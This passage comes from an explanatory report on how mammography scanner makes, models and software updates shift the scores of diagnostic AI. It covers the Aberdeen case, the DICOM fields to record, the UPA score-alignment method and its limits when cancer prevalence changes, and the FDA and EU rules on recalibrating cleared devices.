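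The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few Philips images, which would make this a case of uneven coverage, but they can't rule out differences in image quality or processing. The separate thresholds probably look better than they are, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same women.

### What a manufacturer's name leaves out

In Aberdeen, every image came from the same manufacturer and the same model, and the software version still made a threefold difference. The UK audit shows how many such differences a national programme contains:

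| Model | Machines | Software versions | Processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

The audit found 36 combinations of model and software version across four manufacturers. One breast unit had a Siemens processing setting, named after the unit, that no other Siemens machine in the audit had.

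Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic machines tested by one medical physics department from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at any one time. One version stayed in use for ten years, and others lasted only a year or two. Processing settings could differ between machines with closely related software versions, so the version number alone doesn't identify how the software processed an image.

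Many updates probably have no effect on a diagnostic model, such as those that change only the user interface or security. Release notes for Hologic's software list a higher dose for small breasts and changes to how the skin edge appears, which could affect a model.

Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, counted the versions in a set of about 40,000 women's exams from OPTIMAM, the British database that several of the breast studies used. Hologic supplied 71% of the exams, Siemens 21% and GE 7%. A developer who wanted equal numbers from each could use all 2,934 GE exams and draw 2,934 at random from each of the other two. The Hologic part would then look roughly like this:

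| Hologic software | Exams in the dataset | Expected in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Lorad Selenia, commonest version | 18,431 | 1,887 |
| Lorad Selenia, four other versions | 3,903 | 400 |
| Selenia Dimensions 1.7 | 712 | 73 |
| Selenia Dimensions 1.8 | 1,015 | 104 |
| Selenia Dimensions 1.9 | 2,248 | 230 |
| Selenia Dimensions 1.10 | 2,003 | 205 |
| Selenia Dimensions 1.3 and 1.11 | 334 | 34 |

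The set would be balanced by manufacturer, but 78% of its Hologic exams would come from the Lorad Selenia, a model absent from the audit's 498 machines in 2023 and early 2024. Only about 100 exams would come from version 1.8, which tripled Mia's flags.

Balancing by software version would help with versions that have enough exams, but it can't cover versions the manufacturer hasn't released yet. It can also make software version correlate with the cancer label, because a biopsy confirms a cancer within weeks, while confirming that an exam was normal requires waiting for the next screen, three years later in the UK. The newest version may therefore have confirmed cancers and hardly any confirmed normal exams, and a model trained on such data could flag too many women on every machine that receives the update.

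### Which fields to record

The jump in Aberdeen became visible only when the researchers plotted the share of women flagged by unit and by month. An auditor therefore needs the date and the individual machine as well as the manufacturer. Mackenzie and colleagues list where the DICOM header holds the relevant information:

| What to record | DICOM field |
|---|---|
| Whether the image is raw or processed | (0008,0068) |
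| Model | (0008,1090) |
| Individual machine (station name) | (0008,1010) |
| Date of the image | (0008,0022) |
| Software version | (0018,1020) |
| Image processing | Fujifilm (0008,2111); GE (0018,1400) and (0018,7006); Hologic (0019,1062); Siemens (0019,1010) |
| Dose level | GE and Siemens (0018,7062); Hologic (0019,1049) |
| Anti-scatter grid | (0019,109C) |
| Compression paddle | (0018,11A4), sometimes (0018,7062) |

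*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined other quantities, including tube voltage, compression force and breast thickness. Compression force and breast thickness depend partly on the woman and the radiographer's technique, so differences in them between machines may not come from the equipment.

Storing the full software version and processing text is safest, even if nobody can interpret them yet, because analysts can group similar versions later but can't recover distinctions that were never recorded.

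With these fields, a service can track the share of women the software flags on each machine. If an update raises that share from 11% to 30%, the increase should be clear within the next 100 women, because it is far larger than chance would produce. A fall from 11% to 5% would take a few hundred women to confirm.

Sensitivity takes much longer to check. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each group of interest. At about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means roughly 19,000 to 25,000 exams for each machine type. (Their own figure of 10,000 to 15,000 exams looks too low.)

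A software update can change which exams are flagged while the share flagged stays nearly the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the diagnostic software Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams, all from Siemens machines. The share with the highest score, 10, went from 10.1% to 10.7%. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the number with that score changed by only one.

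Larsen and colleagues could see those changes because both versions scored identical images. Making the same comparison after a machine update would require X-raying the same women twice. De Vries and colleagues suggest that services could monitor their software with realistic breast phantoms, test objects that a unit can image before and after each update.

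## Breast screening: realigning scores for each scanner without new diagnoses

After the software update in Aberdeen, Kheiron needed the mammograms of more than 200 women with confirmed cancer to reset Mia's thresholds. A screening service has to do about 25,000 exams to find that many. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs only the model's scores for recent patients. The method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), is called "unsupervised" because it uses no diagnoses.

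### Matching scores by percentile

UPA assumes that a new scanner changes the scores but not the mix of patients. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score that has the same rank on a familiar one:

1. Collect the model's scores for exams from the scanner on which the developer set the threshold (the reference set) and for recent exams from the new scanner (the alignment set).
2. Work out the cumulative distribution of each set, which gives the share of exams at or below any score.
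3. For each new exam, find the percentile of its score in the alignment set and replace the score with the reference score at that percentile. Between known points, interpolate along a straight line.

Image processing has long used the same technique, called histogram matching, to standardise the brightness of pictures.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the upper ends of the two distributions look like this:

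| Percentile | Score on the reference scanner | Score on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 95th | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 97th | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 98th | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 99th | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A woman scanned on the new machine scores 0.70, which is the 97th percentile for that machine. The 97th percentile on the reference scanner is 0.55, so her score becomes 0.55 and her result changes from positive to negative. A score of 0.73 on the new machine is halfway between its 97th and 98th percentiles and becomes 0.575.

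Without alignment, the model flags about 6.7% of women on the new scanner and 2% on the old one. UPA makes the model flag the same share of patients on every scanner, in this case 2%. For a single yes-or-no decision, this has the same effect as raising the new scanner's threshold from 0.60 to 0.76.

### Tests on four makes of machine

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a standard cancer-detection network on 12,285 exams from OPTIMAM. They set its threshold on 3,221 Hologic exams, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity. They then applied the network to 4,152 IMS Giotto exams from Hungary, and to 3,904 Siemens and 4,115 GE exams from the UK. According to the *Peer Review File* (2023) published with the paper, the AUC was about 0.89 on every make.

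They also tested the method on CAMELYON17, the lymph node collection from the liver audit, using a network trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others that stain them differently. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| Test images | Without UPA | With UPA |
|---|---|---|
| Giotto mammograms | 0.295 | 0.651 |
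| Siemens mammograms | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE mammograms | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| CAMELYON17, fourth hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| CAMELYON17, fifth hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

On the Giotto images, UPA raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from about 65% to 83%. On the other images, the Youden index hardly moved, but UPA still largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The index doesn't measure that balance well because it changes little near the best threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the AUC is 0.89, the best threshold gives a sensitivity and specificity of 81% each and an index of 0.61. Moving the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations can change them to 71% and 88%, which a clinic would notice, but the index falls only to 0.59.

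The large gain on Giotto can't be attributed to the scanner alone, because all the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK. A reviewer asked how the researchers knew that the machine had caused the shift. They replied that cancer was about equally common in the datasets and that UPA had worked despite any unknown differences. This supports using UPA to correct the scores, but it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the machine rather than from differences between the women screened.

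The paper lists Kheiron among its affiliations, and the company would benefit from a way to repair scores without new diagnoses. The network tested was not Mia. The researchers published their code and the network's scores, so others can check the calculations, but the images from the three scanner makes used in the tests are under commercial licences.

### Replacing a scanner and updating its software

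The researchers also simulated changes over time. In one simulation, a clinic with 250 exams a week gradually replaced its Hologic scanner with another make. In the other, it kept the Hologic scanner and added the new one, growing to 500 exams a week. Each week, they fitted UPA separately for each scanner, using the previous two weeks' exams. UPA kept sensitivity and specificity about equal, whereas without it they diverged as the new scanner's share of exams grew.

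To simulate a software update, they sharpened the Hologic images from a certain week onwards. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly, and UPA soon restored it. The correction was delayed because UPA used the previous two weeks' images for alignment. These all came from the old software in the first week after the update, and they did not all come from the new version until the third. The simulated change was also simpler than a real update, which may alter contrast and noise as well as sharpness.

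Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues write that many screening sites collect 500 exams within days, but UPA needs 500 from each scanner, which could take longer. The five Aberdeen units each examined about 70 women a week on average, so each would have needed about seven weeks.

An alignment set of 250 exams was enough to restore the balance in the tests, and results were stable with 500 exams and a reference set of 1,000. These tests used a threshold that flags about a fifth of images. A screening service usually wants to flag far fewer women, so fewer of the alignment exams lie near the threshold. If the target is 5%, only about 12 of 250 women score above the threshold, and chance could leave the true share flagged between about 2% and 8%. With 1,000 women, the range is about 3.6% to 6.4%. The researchers also repeated the mammogram test with a threshold at 90% specificity, and UPA again recovered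 the target.

### Why the AUC can't change

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A woman who scores higher than another on the new scanner also has a higher percentile, so UPA gives her a higher reference score. UPA therefore keeps patients from the same scanner in the same order, and the AUC for that scanner doesn't change.

One reviewer thought this would limit UPA to "very few special situations", because mammography machines differ so much between manufacturers that the AUC would usually change too. The researchers answered that the AUC had held up on every make they tested. It also held up for Google's system in London. But Hickman and colleagues' density network, trained on Hologic images, had an AUC of 0.56 on GE images. Aligning its scores would have made the share of women flagged on GE machines look normal, but the choice of which women to flag would still have been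 close to random.

UPA can change the AUC pooled across scanners because it aligns each scanner's scores separately. In the earlier example, where one scanner added a point to everyone's score and half the patients on each scanner were ill, UPA would remove the extra point and raise the pooled AUC from 0.74 to 0.76.

### A scanner moved to a high-risk clinic

UPA attributes any difference between the two distributions to the scanner, so if the prevalence has changed, it will remove a real difference. Suppose that among 1,000 women at a screening service, 10 have cancer, and the model flags 20 women, 7 of whom have it. The service then moves the scanner, with its software unchanged, to a clinic for high-risk women, where 50 in every 1,000 have cancer.

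| Per 1,000 women | With cancer | Flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening service | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| High-risk clinic, original scores | 50 | 47 | 35 |
| High-risk clinic, after UPA | 50 | 20 | at most 20 |

The original scores were right, and the model still found 70% of cancers with them. UPA lowers the scores until only 2% of women are above the threshold, so the model can't find more than 40% of cancers. The share of women flagged is the same as before the move, so anyone monitoring only that number wouldn't notice the problem. A service that uses UPA therefore has to monitor the original scores as well. Moving a scanner from a high-risk clinic to a screening service would cause the opposite error, too many false alarms.

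The liver audit's threshold that needed no diagnoses made this error on the Philips scanner, because it also fixed the share of patients flagged.

Small differences in prevalence matter less. In the mammogram tests, cancer was present in 2.5% of the reference images and in 1.8% or 1.9% of the others. If a threshold flagged 5% of the reference images and caught 80% of those with cancer, UPA would flag 5% of images from a new scanner when it should flag 4.5%.

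If the new prevalence is known, an analyst can resample the reference set to match it. In the example, a reference set in which 5% of women have cancer would have 4.7% of its scores above the threshold, the same share as at the clinic, so UPA would not change the scores. But a service that has just replaced its scanner may not know whether its patients have changed too.

### New patients or a new scanner?

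A reviewer raised this as a major issue, asking how an automatic procedure would avoid correcting the wrong kind of change. In response, the researchers used the pathology images to simulate a change in prevalence alone. The more the prevalence changed, the more UPA altered the scores. A large correction is therefore a useful sign that something has changed, but it doesn't show the cause. The researchers suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can check for other causes, and not using UPA automatically if the cause is unclear.

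A later paper by some of the same researchers (Roschewitz and colleagues, on identifying dataset shifts) automates part of that check. Its method first tests whether the model's scores or the image features differ from those in the reference set. If they do, it estimates the new prevalence from the scores, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was prevalence. If it remains, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether the prevalence changed as well.

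With 500 images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence changes and 87% of changes in the images. When the prevalence and the proportion of women changed together, it was right 75% of the time. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of ages or sexes, since both change the images. The prevalence changes in the tests were also large, such as pneumonia rising from 4% to 20% of chest X-rays. Among 500 women at a screening service, a rise in prevalence from 0.8% to 1.2% means six cancers instead of four, a difference no test could reliably detect.

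The paper discloses that Ben Glocker, who worked on both studies, works part-time for the company DeepHealth and holds a research chair partly named after Kheiron.

### Setting each scanner's threshold from diagnosed cases

The alternative is to use diagnoses to choose a threshold for each scanner, as Kheiron did in Aberdeen and Blum and colleagues did in Switzerland. On ProFound AI's scale of 0 to 100, the best shared threshold for the Swiss exams was 23, while the best separate thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. With separate thresholds, the share of women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. Differences between the women can't easily explain the gap between machines, because after adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score was still 6.4 on Philips, 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on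 GE.

Thresholds set from diagnosed cases can reflect how well the model separates cancers from healthy breasts on each machine, which UPA can't take into account. The separate thresholds flagged about twice the share of women on GE as on Philips, whereas UPA would have made the shares equal. It isn't certain that the unequal shares were better, because the GE threshold depended on only 21 cancers. A threshold set from diagnosed cases also remains valid if only the prevalence changes, though the screening service may then prefer a different balance of errors.

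Moving the threshold leaves the scores on different scales. A score of 30 is well above the Swiss threshold for Philips but below the one for Siemens. Blum and colleagues warn that radiologists who read images from several machines could wrongly dismiss a suspicious finding because its score is low. UPA avoids this by putting all scores on the reference scale.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and the observed share of cancers. It was 0.13 on the reference scanner. On a new scanner, it was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 after. Even 0.13 is a large error when about 2% of images show cancer, and it probably arose because 22.7% of the training images showed cancer. The aligned scores are therefore consistent across scanners, but they aren't true probabilities.

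Kelly and colleagues reset the thresholds of Google's system in London mainly from the share of women flagged, without waiting for diagnoses. Like UPA, this method can't distinguish a change in the scanner from a change in how many women have cancer. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues present UPA as a correction to use between regular audits against human readers. A service could therefore align the scores soon after an update and check the result once enough diagnoses are available.

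### Which scanners must the test data cover?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before a company can sell it. Its rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers software that helps doctors judge lesions they have already found. The test data must include enough cases from important subsets, including those "defined by image acquisition characteristics", to estimate the software's performance in each, with a confidence interval. The labelling must describe compatible imaging hardware and summarise the test results by imaging equipment, among other factors.

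The rule sets no minimum number of cases and no maximum width for the confidence interval. It also doesn't specify whether "equipment" means the manufacturer, the model or the software version. A company that broke down its results only by manufacturer might therefore comply without revealing a difference like the one between versions 1.7 and 1.8 in Aberdeen. Software that also searches for the lesions comes under a separate section.

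The EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention makes of scanner, but it has a general requirement that a device intended for use with other equipment must be safe in that combination. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI. Their test data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting in which the system will be used. That could reasonably include the local scanners, though the Act doesn't name them. These duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

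### May a cleared device recalibrate itself?

In the US, a company may realign a device's scores for each scanner without a new submission if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers the change. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Without one, a company normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition (2025) keeps those three parts. Both are non-binding guidance.

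The 2024 edition addresses several features of a method like UPA. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that companies limit the range of those changes. Changes can differ between hospitals if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. A plan can also add new makes, models or versions of an imaging system.

Each change needs tests with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. UPA runs without diagnoses, so a company would probably have to show beforehand, on diagnosed cases from several scanners, that the procedure keeps sensitivity and specificity within set limits. The company could also cap the size of the correction and stop the procedure if the patient mix appeared to have changed.

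The guidance covers changes to the diagnostic software, but in Aberdeen the X-ray units changed and Mia didn't. A plan would help in such a case only if it allowed Mia to be adjusted for changes in other companies' machines.

The FDA's *Product Classification* defines one class of radiology software as software that uses machine learning to take measurements from images, with planned modifications as part of its design. The classification dates from February 2023, and a Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), added it to the regulations in June 2026.

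The FDA has refused to go much further. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that Harrison.ai asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology AI from review under certain conditions. The FDA turned the petition down on April 1, 2026, and pointed companies to change control plans instead. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily notice changes that affect a device's safety. The FDA disagreed, partly because a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

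Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, changes that could affect the safety or performance of a certified device may need approval from the notified body that certified it. The AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that its provider defined in advance and that the original assessment covered don't require a new assessment. It is unclear whether UPA would count as learning, since it adjusts the scores without changing the network.
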